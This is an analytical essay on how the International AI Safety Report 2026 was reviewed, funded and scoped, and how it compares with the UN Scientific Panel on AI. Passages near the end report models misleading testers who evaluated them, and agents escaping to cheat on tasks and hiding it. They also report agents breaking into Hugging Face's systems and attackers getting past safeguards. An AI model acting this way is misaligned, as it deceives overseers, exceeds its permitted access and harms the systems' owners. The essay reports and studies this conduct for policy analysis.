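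The team then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, the Senior Advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Bengio and the writers have not published how long reviewers had, whether there was a second round, or whether reviewers were told how their comments were handled.

Only some of the dates are public:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | Planning phase |
| 3 June 2025 | Estimated start of the UK contract that paid the writers |
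| End of November 2025 | Cut-off for evidence |
| 3 February 2026 | Publication |
| 31 March 2026 | End of the contract and of Bengio's term as Chair |

The consolidated draft probably went out in the autumn of 2025, after the planning phase and before the United States left the panel.

The cut-off was not quite strict. The edition cites a paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, that the developer posted in early December, and it covers Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in mid-November. The writers were therefore still adding material late, perhaps after outside organisations had sent their comments. Late additions are useful in a fast-moving field, but company and civil society reviewers may never have seen them, because under the 2024 rules only the panel receives a near-final version.

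The Key Updates seem to have had a lighter review than the full editions. In the second one, which the UK government published in November 2025, the Secretariat and writers thanked only three people by name for their comments: Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn. All three were also informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. Collecting comments from dozens of organisations would take too long for a short report on recent developments.

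### Who the outside reviewers were

Thirty of the 48 organisations are listed as civil society. Most are think tanks, research institutes or learned bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Royal Society. The category is loose, since it also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

The 30 reviewing organisations come from a wider range of countries than the writers do. The African Centre for Technology Studies is in Kenya, and other reviewers work in India, Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye. They could have caught some mistakes that a mostly British and American team might miss. But five of them, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment, were not outsiders, because they also had someone on the writing team.

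The 18 industry reviewers range from the largest AI developers to small firms such as Digital Umuganda of Rwanda and Qhala of Kenya. Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and LG AI Research and Naver of South Korea also build general-purpose models. Others, including the consultancy Deloitte and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mainly use, test or distribute AI.

No Chinese company is on the list, which is a significant gap. The edition gives 12 examples of language systems. Five come from companies that reviewed the draft (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, LG and OpenAI) and five from Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu). OpenAI could correct any mistakes about GPT-5 before publication, but Alibaba could not do so for Qwen3 unless China's panel member raised them. The French developer Mistral is also missing. It is unclear whether the Secretariat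 did not invite these companies or they declined.

### Whether the companies influenced the text

A company that reviews a draft about its own products has an interest in softer wording, and it knows things about those products that the writers cannot check. It can improve its image without asking for anything false, by pointing to a favourable study or asking for more context. The risk is greater here because companies also produce much of the evidence about their own systems.

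Reviewers only comment on the draft, and the writers and Chair decide what to change. Having companies review the draft also reduces factual mistakes. Civil society organisations outnumbered companies among the reviewers and could press for opposite changes.

The published report includes several points that AI developers might have preferred to leave out. It says that AI risk management remains largely voluntary and that the pace of development can lead companies to put speed first. It also says that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. These points are evidence against heavy interference by developers, though only the earlier drafts could show whether the original wording was stronger.

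The publication page for the first edition by Bengio and colleagues went too far in denying that industry had any influence over the content. The same paragraph thanked industry leaders for "valuable input", which the writers had included "where needed". Input that changes a text influences it, even when it only corrects an error. The 2026 edition's claim that the writing team had full discretion is more defensible.

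The list of 18 companies also understates the industry's involvement. The informal reviewers include James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. The report gives employers for its writers and Senior Advisers but not for these reviewers, so a reader has to recognise their names or look them up.

### What counts as good evidence

The rules the UK government published in 2024 acknowledge that not all sources will have gone through peer review, in which independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Reports must still be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources", evaluate the evidence impartially and acknowledge its limitations. The rules do not define "high-quality", so the writers and the Chair have to judge each source's quality.

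About half of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition are to preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. About a quarter are to journals, books or conference proceedings, and most of the rest are to company documents and reports by research organisations. The share of preprints may be lower in the section on employment, because these 100 references mainly support the chapter on how AI works, a subject where researchers rely heavily on preprints.

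A stricter rule allowing only peer-reviewed sources would have made the report much less useful, because peer review often takes many months and the writers would have had to leave out most of the research on models released in 2025. Without such a rule, the report's own reviewers do some of the work that journal reviewers would normally do. They have to notice weak studies in a very long list of references while also commenting on the text's structure, balance and wording.

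The asterisks that mark industry-affiliated references give readers some help, but the team did not apply its rule for them consistently. Several well-known papers written mainly by company researchers have no asterisk:

- the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models
- a Google paper on prompting models to reason in steps
- OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions
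- the AlphaFold 3 paper, by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs

All four appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, which may be why the team left them unmarked, but the printed rule makes no exception for such papers. The team also marked some sources by mistake. OpenScholar, a system for searching scientific literature, has an asterisk even though most of its authors worked at the University of Washington or the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The asterisks are therefore a useful warning about individual sources, but a poor basis for calculating how much of the report depends on industry.

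The report does not mark citations of its own contributors' work. For example, the writers Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej and the Senior Adviser Arvind Narayanan helped write a proposal it cites, which calls for developers to publish transparency reports. Some self-citation is unavoidable when leading researchers review their own field, and readers can find it by comparing the contributor list with the names on cited works.

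### What readers can and cannot check

The rules require reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing". They also call for an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. The UK government states in its web notice that the rules will ensure openness and transparency, among other things.

The 2026 edition only partly meets these standards. It names the contributors and gives an affiliation for each writer and Senior Adviser, but it includes no declarations of interests such as shares, consultancy work or research funding from AI companies. An affiliation would not show, for example, that a university professor's laboratory received money from a developer.

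No declarations, review comments or writers' responses appear to have been published elsewhere either. The IPCC publishes much more, releasing its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished.

Readers can therefore check who took part, trace a claim to its source, judge whether the source supports it, and compare the 2026 edition with earlier ones. But they cannot find out whether OpenAI asked for a change, whether a civil society group opposed it, or why the writers chose one version over the other. They also cannot tell whether a listed organisation sent detailed comments on every chapter or a few lines on one.

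Officials and company employees may speak less frankly if every comment is published, and some would probably refuse to take part if their names appeared beside each one. The team could avoid most of this problem by publishing the main comments without names, along with its replies. Readers would then know which findings reviewers had contested and how the writers had defended them.

### The Secretariat

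Fourteen named staff ran the process. Nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI for the British government, and five at Mila.

The 2024 rules make the Secretariat responsible for all administration, including delivering the report on time and to a high standard. Its staff handle the recruitment of writers and advise the Chair on whom to choose. They form the panel with the participating governments, convene it, collect its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also meet the Chair regularly and advise him on making the report suitable for policymakers.

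The Secretariat has no authority to settle the text, but some of its tasks could influence it in ways that contributors might not notice. A person who collates hundreds of comments has to decide which ones to group together and which to bring to a writer's attention. Advice on what suits policymakers can also affect what goes into a summary and how bluntly it is worded.

The Chair's limited hours make this support more important. Bengio's post takes 26 days a year, or half a day a week, according to a minister's answer of December 2025 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). He may well work more than that, but nobody could check a report of this size alone in 26 days. He must therefore rely heavily on the writers and the Secretariat to show him the decisions that need his judgement.

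### Who paid for it

Procurement notices give the clearest information about money. In April 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that then oversaw the AI Security Institute, said it planned to pay Mila £720,000 for work on the 2026 edition. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), Mila would find, employ and pay the technical specialists who wrote the content, and the designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. DSIT confirmed the award on 19 May and expected the contract to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

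The amount is 3.6 times the value of Mila's contract for the first edition, which the UK government put at £200,000 in August 2024. The two figures may not cover the same work, because DSIT signed the earlier contract three months after the interim report came out. The budget for the 2026 edition works out at less than £22,000 for each of the 33 writers, most of whom had jobs elsewhere, and it also had to pay for designers and other staff.

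In a separate notice, DSIT (2025) recorded a contract worth up to £62,820 with the translation company Acolad, running from September 2025 to February 2026. The two contracts total about £783,000. That excludes the salaries of the nine Secretariat staff at the AI Security Institute and any pay for Bengio, which are not in the minister's answer. It also excludes the time that panel members and reviewers contributed at their employers' expense. The full cost of the edition is therefore unknown, but probably much higher.

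DSIT awarded the Mila contract without a competition. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that paying them through "Yoshua's organisation" would link them directly to him. It also cited Mila's expertise and large number of deep learning researchers.

DSIT indicated in the notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but did not include the assessment's contents. Such an assessment covers conflicts of interest in awarding a public contract, so it does not replace declarations by the people who wrote or reviewed the report.

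DSIT wrote in its April procurement notice that the Secretary of State had agreed to extend Bengio's appointment by 12 months to deliver the next edition. The minister's answer gives an end date of 31 March 2026, so Bengio was still formally in post when the edition came out.

The notice also partly fills a gap in the rules, because the 2024 provisions on the Chair's powers applied only to the first report. DSIT said his role for the 2026 edition included the final scope, the choice of writers and Senior Advisers, and the management of drafting, but it did not mention the final wording.

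### Crown ownership and the series number

The 2026 edition carries the notice "Crown owned 2026". In British law, Crown copyright covers work that civil servants produce as part of their duties, but the Crown can also own work by other people who transfer their rights to it. "Crown owned" fits a text by writers who did not work for the government.

The British government owns the text but has little control over it after publication, because the edition is available under the Open Government Licence. Anyone may copy, translate, adapt or sell the material as long as they credit the source. Reusing third-party material may need separate permission, and nobody may use the licence to imply official endorsement.

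The recommended citation lists DSIT, a British ministry, as the international report's issuing institution and gives the report number DSIT 2026/001. That listing is now out of date because the UK government announced in July 2026 that it was dividing DSIT's functions among other departments.

The UK government withdrew the first edition's page from its own website and directed readers to a separate site for the series, where updates and future reports would appear. The separate site looks more international, but the move did not change the ownership.

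### How independent the report is from the UK government

The UK government has considerable power over the report, but not over its wording:

| Matter | Who decided or controlled it for the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Appointment of the Chair | UK technology secretary |
| Known funding | UK government |
| Secretariat | AI Security Institute and Mila |
| Writers and Senior Advisers | Chair |
| Scope | Chair, after consultation |
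| Final wording | Chair, with the writing team |
| Copyright and official report number | UK government |

The UK government's list of July 2025 gives Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser, as Britain's panel member, and he is named in the 2026 edition's recommended citation. DSIT, which commissioned and funded the report, could therefore comment on the draft through one of its senior scientists, though his comments formally had no more weight than those of any other panel member.

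The government's strongest influence is its power to stop supporting the series. Bengio's term and Mila's contract both ended eight weeks after publication, so another edition would need a new decision by ministers. Even without instructions from officials, a Chair or Secretariat might avoid an argument with the government that pays for the work. Ministers would find it much harder to suppress a finished report, since the writers and the panel would already have seen the text.

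There is no public evidence that the UK dictated any finding, but it is harder to tell whether it influenced the choice of subjects. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias. The 2026 edition, whose planning began that month, also dropped bias as a subject. The timing may be a coincidence, since Bengio attributed the narrower scope to wide consultation.

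The government's relations with AI companies raise a related concern. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and the government has signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both companies reviewed the draft. The institute works with developers on research and testing, so its staff could have a reason to avoid offending them. Nothing published suggests that either agreement covers the report.

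In its *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, the UK government transferred the AI Security Institute, which hosts the Secretariat, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office also took on responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. The transfer came too late to affect the 2026 edition. If the institute still provides the Secretariat for the next edition, the staff who collect reviewers' comments will work in the department responsible for the government's AI strategy.

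## What changed from the first edition

The 2026 edition is shorter and narrower than the first, and different people led the writing, though Bengio remained Chair. The report still addresses the same three questions and sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The biggest change is that it no longer has separate sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

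| | First edition, January 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 298 pages | 220 pages |
| Pages before the reference list | 229 | 156 |
| References | 1,366 | 1,451 |
| Chair, writers, advisers and panel members | 96 | 92 |
| Leaders of the writing | Sören Mindermann (scientific lead), Daniel Privitera (lead writer) | Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl (lead writers) |
| Other writers | Writing group of 28 | 3 chapter leads, 4 core writers, writing group of 24 |
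| Organisations that reviewed drafts | 33 | 48 |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
| Summaries | Key findings (2 pages), executive summary (10 pages) | Key developments (1 page), executive summary (3 pages) |
| Publisher | UK government | UK government |
| Place of publication | UK government website | The series' own website |

The text before the references is about a third shorter in the 2026 report than in the first edition, though this comparison is approximate because the page designs differ. The number of references rose by 6%.

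The number of contributors fell slightly, although the official descriptions suggest that it rose. In his foreword to the first edition, which the UK government published, Bengio credited 96 experts, the same number as in the table. The second edition's figure of "over 100" must include people outside the groups in the table.

More organisations reviewed the second edition than the first, and OpenAI was among the additions. The list became narrower in one respect, because it no longer includes any Chinese companies. The 2025 list had included Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models.

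### Which sections went

Most of the cuts came in the chapter on risks, which went from 13 sections on particular risks to eight.

| Part of the report | First edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How developers build AI; current capabilities; capabilities in coming years | The same three subjects, with the last now covering the period to 2030 |
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | The same four subjects, with fake content widened to include criminal activity |
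| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |
| Open-weight models | Last section of the risks chapter | A section of the risk management chapter |
| Risk management | Overview; technical and societal challenges; risk assessment; training and monitoring methods; privacy methods | Technical and institutional challenges; risk management practices; safeguards and monitoring; societal resilience |

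A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope excludes. The edition also drops the sections on the global research divide and market concentration, which the footnote does not mention. The six dropped sections filled about 38 pages of the first edition, and the longest, on the environment, took up 11. The 2026 edition also cuts six pages on technical methods for protecting privacy. Together, these cuts account for more than half of the reduction in the main text.

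Most of the subjects kept from the first edition did not gain space. Loss of control went from about ten pages to eight, and biological and chemical risks from nine to seven. But the whole chapter shrank by nearly half, so loss of control now takes up about 15% of it, up from 10%. A reader who judges importance by share of the chapter will think the report now puts more emphasis on loss of control.

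The new section on human autonomy covers people's growing reliance on AI for thinking and company. The other new section, on societal resilience, covers what happens after safeguards fail, which had no section of its own in the first edition. Moving the discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also changed its focus from how such models affect risk to how people can manage them.

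Each section's notes on recent developments, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers are only partly new. Bengio and colleagues present them as new features in the introduction, but Bengio's foreword to the first edition had already said that the text highlighted evidence gaps and policymakers' main challenges.

### The reasons for narrowing the scope

Bengio gave three reasons for focusing the report on emerging risks. The first was "extensive consultation", though he did not say whom the team had consulted or what those people had asked for. He also wrote that a rigorous review is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

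The argument from uncertainty is somewhat persuasive. A group of specialists can help officials most where the evidence is hard to judge, as with a handful of laboratory studies in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. Officials need less help with the question of whether hiring software discriminates, because there is already a substantial body of research on it.

But the boundary around "emerging" risks is unclear. The 2026 edition includes scams, deepfakes and falling demand for young writers, none of which requires a more powerful model. Energy use is plausibly a frontier risk too, because the largest AI models need a great deal of computing power. Bengio made that connection in his January 2025 note on OpenAI's o3 model at the front of the first edition, where he listed energy use, jobs and loss of control among the subjects that the new results affected.

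Leaving the other subjects to the UN panel was reasonable, but the panel was not ready. Governments had only proposed it when the team was planning the 2026 edition, and the General Assembly had not yet appointed the panel's members when the edition came out. The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, and Xinhua listed seven areas from it, including environmental implications and human rights. Because the first edition's evidence ended in December 2024, governments that relied on the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel went about 19 months without a new international assessment of those subjects.

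### Whether the change neglects present harms

An obvious objection to the new scope is that it favours possible harms over current ones. People already lose opportunities because of biased systems, and data centres already use electricity and water. A review backed by 29 countries draws officials' attention to whatever it covers, so leaving these subjects out may make them look less urgent.

The objection reflects an old division among researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the words used in AI ethics papers with those used in AI safety papers. Algorithmic bias, fairness and the unequal effects of climate change appear mainly in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risks appear only in the safety papers. The first edition covered both sets of topics, and the 2026 edition moved towards the safety topics.

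No prominent researcher seems to have publicly criticized the narrower scope. The closest thing is Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), which points out that the first edition covers discrimination in more detail than the second, which touches on it only briefly. It also notes that the first edition calls for a range of perspectives and stakeholders to reduce bias, while the nearest passage it found in the second is about open models letting more of the world take part in developing AI. The article quotes no one who objects to the change, and it wrongly includes the environment among the threats the 2026 edition covers.

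Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration to justify the narrower scope. The declaration's text supports a broad report as well as a narrow one, so it shows that the terms governments had agreed allowed the narrower scope, but not that the choice was wise.

The 2026 edition does cover present harms, including some that affect certain groups more than others. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report gave one example in its launch announcement, citing a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in the simulated undressing of women. The edition kept the present harms that fitted its definition and dropped others that are supported by at least as much evidence.

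Market concentration is the hardest omission to defend. The first edition gave it five pages, but the 2026 edition has no section on it, or on the use of AI by politicians against their opponents. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview for the launch, the Chair said that both of these issues of power deserved more attention. He worried that people overlook them, including how AI could create or preserve monopolies.

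Narrowing the scope was defensible for a team with about a year to work, but the team did it too early. It could have kept a few pages on each dropped subject until the UN panel had published something. An official who wants the series' account of bias or copyright now has to use the first edition, and most of the models that edition describes are obsolete.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The 2026 edition is more specific than the first about how AI might develop. Its section on capabilities by 2030 includes four scenarios from the OECD, which worked with the report team to fit them into the text.

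| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need close supervision | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Five decades of rapid growth in computing power per chip |
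| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise their own plans | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

The OECD also describes how each scenario could develop from 2025. Progress might stall, for instance, if larger training runs brought smaller gains or investors withdrew. The scenarios give policymakers something concrete to plan for. A labour ministry could check whether its retraining schemes would cope with each of the four. But the OECD calls all four plausible and does not say how likely each is, so the scenarios don't help a ministry choose if it has money to prepare for only one.

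The forecasts include numerical estimates. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027. The equivalent figure for 2030 was 75%. They expected only limited use of self-driving vehicles in 2030 because of public resistance, regulation and infrastructure.

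In a pilot study, forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a question on which the scenarios differ. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record of prediction, put it at 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These are small groups guessing about something unprecedented, but the gap between 8% and 20% is more useful to a policymaker than the bare statement that experts disagree.

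Bengio and colleagues also extrapolate from existing trends. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000. They consider growth at this rate technically feasible until around 2030, although the next generation of models could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each to train.

### How one forecast has fared

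The edition's projection for programming is the easiest to compare with later events. It is based on the longest software tasks that AI agents can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. By late 2025 that length was about 30 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that rate continued, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

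The International AI Safety Report 2026 then warns that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many workplaces, and that performance falls as tasks get longer. It adds that the test tasks are tidier than real work, in which programmers have incomplete information and must coordinate with others.

The length of task that AI agents can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two short reports between the editions, gave a length of more than two hours at a 50% success rate. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report likewise announced that AI could complete some tasks of "multiple hours". The 2026 edition's list of key developments gives half an hour. Both figures can be correct, but someone who read only the announcement would think AI agents much more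 dependable than someone who read the report.

Taking 30 minutes at the end of November 2025 as the starting point, the projected length after *m* months is:

30 × 2^(*m*/7) minutes

On that trend, AI would handle tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes a year later, and eight-hour tasks only in spring 2028. Progress was faster, and by December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough, because "often" may mean less than 80% of the time and everyday projects differ from the test, but AI seems to have been more than a year ahead of the trend.

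AI also advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2026, the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) included a solution to a longstanding open problem in its AI news for the month, and by December AI had solved several famous ones. These results do not settle the FrontierMath forecast, which was about answering a set share of undergraduate questions rather than solving open problems. They do suggest that the forecast measured the wrong thing, since by 2026 the interesting question was how much new mathematics AI could produce.

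The OECD's first scenario, in which capabilities stay close to their 2025 level, is therefore out of date. The other three remain possible because progress could still slow before 2030. The advice to prepare for several outcomes has held up better than the middle of the range.

### The Chair's note and the Key Updates

Bengio had faced the problem of late developments before the first edition was published, when he added his note on o3. The note also covered R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model showed that developers were making such systems cheaper. He told readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote the risk assessments.

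In the note, Bengio suggested that giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem might overcome earlier limits. A year later, the 2026 edition named this technique as one of the main sources of progress. But the note was only two pages long and had a single author. It could warn readers that parts of the text were becoming outdated, but it could not revise them.

A yearly report goes out of date quickly, and the Key Updates were a more thorough attempt to keep it current. Each is about a tenth as long as a full edition and covers a limited subject.

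| | First Key Update | Second Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and what they mean for risks | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Lead writers | Clare and Prunkl | Clare and Prunkl |
| Writing group | 16 people | 11 people |

The first update gave newer figures on capabilities. In August 2025 the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering more than 100 subjects, while models from early 2024 answered less than 5%. The update also reported that some models had recognised when they were being tested and misled the testers, though mostly in laboratory conditions.

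The first update explained why stronger safeguards were needed, and the second described developers' progress. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a published framework for managing frontier risks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. But skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

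Bengio and colleagues promised in Transformer that the updates would be timely and meet the report's high standards. The updates received light review, with five named outside reviewers for the first and three for the second, but the team could correct any mistakes in the next full edition.

The timing of the updates was less satisfactory. According to AAP, the aim was to publish them "continually" before the second edition. Nothing appeared for more than eight months after the first edition, and then two updates came out within six weeks, only a few months before the second. Policymakers would have gained more from an update in the spring or summer of 2025. The Australian Government's web page *First key update* (2025) still listed only two updates when officials revised it on 1 June 2026.

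The 2026 edition became outdated as quickly as the first. It described risk management as largely voluntary, but Hiscott and colleagues reported that by July 2026 the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the government could assess the model. They also reported that it had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities.

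The edition's statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control also needs to be read carefully. The AI agents whose escapes Bengio described to the UN Security Council in September had broken out to cheat on tasks, and they altered their answers to hide this. These incidents do not strictly contradict the statement, because the edition defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. But a government still relying on the February text in September would have had a far too reassuring picture of what AI agents were doing.

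### New lead writers and chapter leads

Mindermann was the scientific lead of the first edition, and Privitera was its lead writer. The 2026 edition had two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, and no scientific lead. The first edition directed questions about its content to the scientific lead, while the 2026 edition gives only the Secretariat's address.

The handover was gradual. Both Key Updates list Privitera and Mindermann, who had led the broad first edition, in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026", while the 2026 edition lists them as advisers to the Chair for the planning phase. The earlier label suggests that they did more than advise, and that they were still in charge when planning began for the narrower 2026 edition. The new scope therefore can't be attributed simply to the new lead writers. Nobody has published a reason for the change of leadership.

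The second edition added three chapter leads. In the first edition, 28 writers worked directly under the two leaders. The chapter leads could check that the sections of a chapter were consistent before the lead writers reviewed the whole report. This would have been especially useful because both lead writers were new to a full edition.

Only one of the nine people ranked above the writing group in 2026, Philip Fox, had helped write the first edition. Half of the 24-member writing group had, including Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor. The people with experience of making a full report were therefore mostly the writing group's specialists, together with Privitera and Mindermann.

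There was much more continuity among the Senior Advisers. Their number fell from 32 to 24, but 23 of the 24 had advised on the first edition. The only newcomer was Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Nearly all the advisers who reviewed the narrower second edition had therefore seen the broader first one, and knew what Bengio and the writers had taken out. None publicly withdrew over the cuts, though that does not mean they all approved.

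## The UN Scientific Panel and the future of the series

The 2026 edition came out about two weeks before the India AI Impact Summit, whose discussions it was meant to inform. Since then, the United Nations has set up a scientific panel, which Bengio co-leads, that reports every year and covers many of the same topics. Governments therefore have to decide whether they still need a separate report and, if so, who should produce it.

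### The report in New Delhi

Both ministers who wrote forewords to the edition by Bengio and colleagues linked it to the summit. Kanishka Narayan, writing for the UK, said the report would be "showcased" there. Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote for India, the summit's host, so the Indian government was publicly associated with the report before the summit opened.

Few public sources describe what happened to the report in New Delhi. Bengio and some of the Senior Advisers spoke there, but no known account mentions a formal presentation to heads of government.

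The summit's declaration mentions neither the report nor the UN panel. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the closest passage, the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

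The declaration does name other documents and projects. For example, the signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI and recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. But these were voluntary initiatives connected with the summit, whereas the report came from outside the summit.

Of the 29 countries with a nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, 27 endorsed the declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. The United States endorsed it too, although it had declined to back the report two weeks earlier. Leaving the report out may have made it easier to agree on a text that suited both the report's supporters and the United States, but nothing published shows that any government asked for the omission.

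The Paris summit had also ended without naming the report, so governments last acknowledged it in a joint summit statement at Seoul in May 2024. Before the New Delhi negotiations, Bengio told Transformer that he did not foresee treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. Afterwards, Stuart Russell, one of the Senior Advisers, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) and said the most important thing was that there were any at all.

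### How the UN set up its panel

The idea of a UN panel came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. UN members took it up in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus.

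The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all UN member states discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel's annual report to the Dialogue covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Like the International AI Safety Report, it synthesises existing research and does not prescribe policy.

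The UN chose the panel's members through an open call in the autumn of 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly made the final decision. UN News (2026) reported that the selection considered geography and gender as well as expertise. No more than two members may share a nationality.

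The United States, which had let the resolution pass without a vote in August, asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and two countries abstained. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

American policy towards both assessments therefore changed over the same winter. When the United States withdrew from the AI report, it also withdrew its nominee. It could not do the same at the UN, because panel members serve in a personal capacity. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, sit on the UN panel, although the United States voted against it.

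The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio holds his UN post through a vote of 40 colleagues, whereas the UK government appointed him to chair the AI report.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after that first meeting and five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The topics in its seven subject areas include health, education, agriculture, the economy, child safety and culture, as well as the environmental and human rights questions that the 2026 edition left out. According to the report's website, its central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities".

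That warning could have come from the International AI Safety Report. In his launch statement, as quoted by Xinhua, Bengio also addressed catastrophic harm, saying science could not rule it out as capabilities increase. Ressa put more emphasis on economic and political forces, arguing that AI's benefits would not come from the pressures that now drive its development. The panel also has a mandate to assess opportunities, but both co-chairs spoke mainly about danger at the launch.

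The panel's first thematic brief overlapped more with the subject matter of the International AI Safety Report. During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 21 September the panel published an assessment of the incident and summarised it in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

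Bengio said in the release that researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

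The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would remain controllable. It reached this careful position quickly and released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready for the General Assembly's high-level week. The Key Updates were also less polished so that they could be published sooner.

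The brief and the 2026 edition define loss of control differently:

| Document | Definition of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 2026 edition, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear path to regaining it |
| UN brief, September 2026 | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |

The UN definition is easier to meet. If people try to stop an agent and only succeed after a day, that might count as a loss of control under the brief but not under the 2026 edition. An official who compared the two documents without checking their definitions could overestimate how much the risk grew between February and September. Bengio had a leading role in both documents, yet they define the term differently, so other bodies are unlikely to agree on a definition without a deliberate effort.

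### How the two bodies compare

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Political basis | Statements at summits and an agreement announced by the UK | General Assembly resolution |
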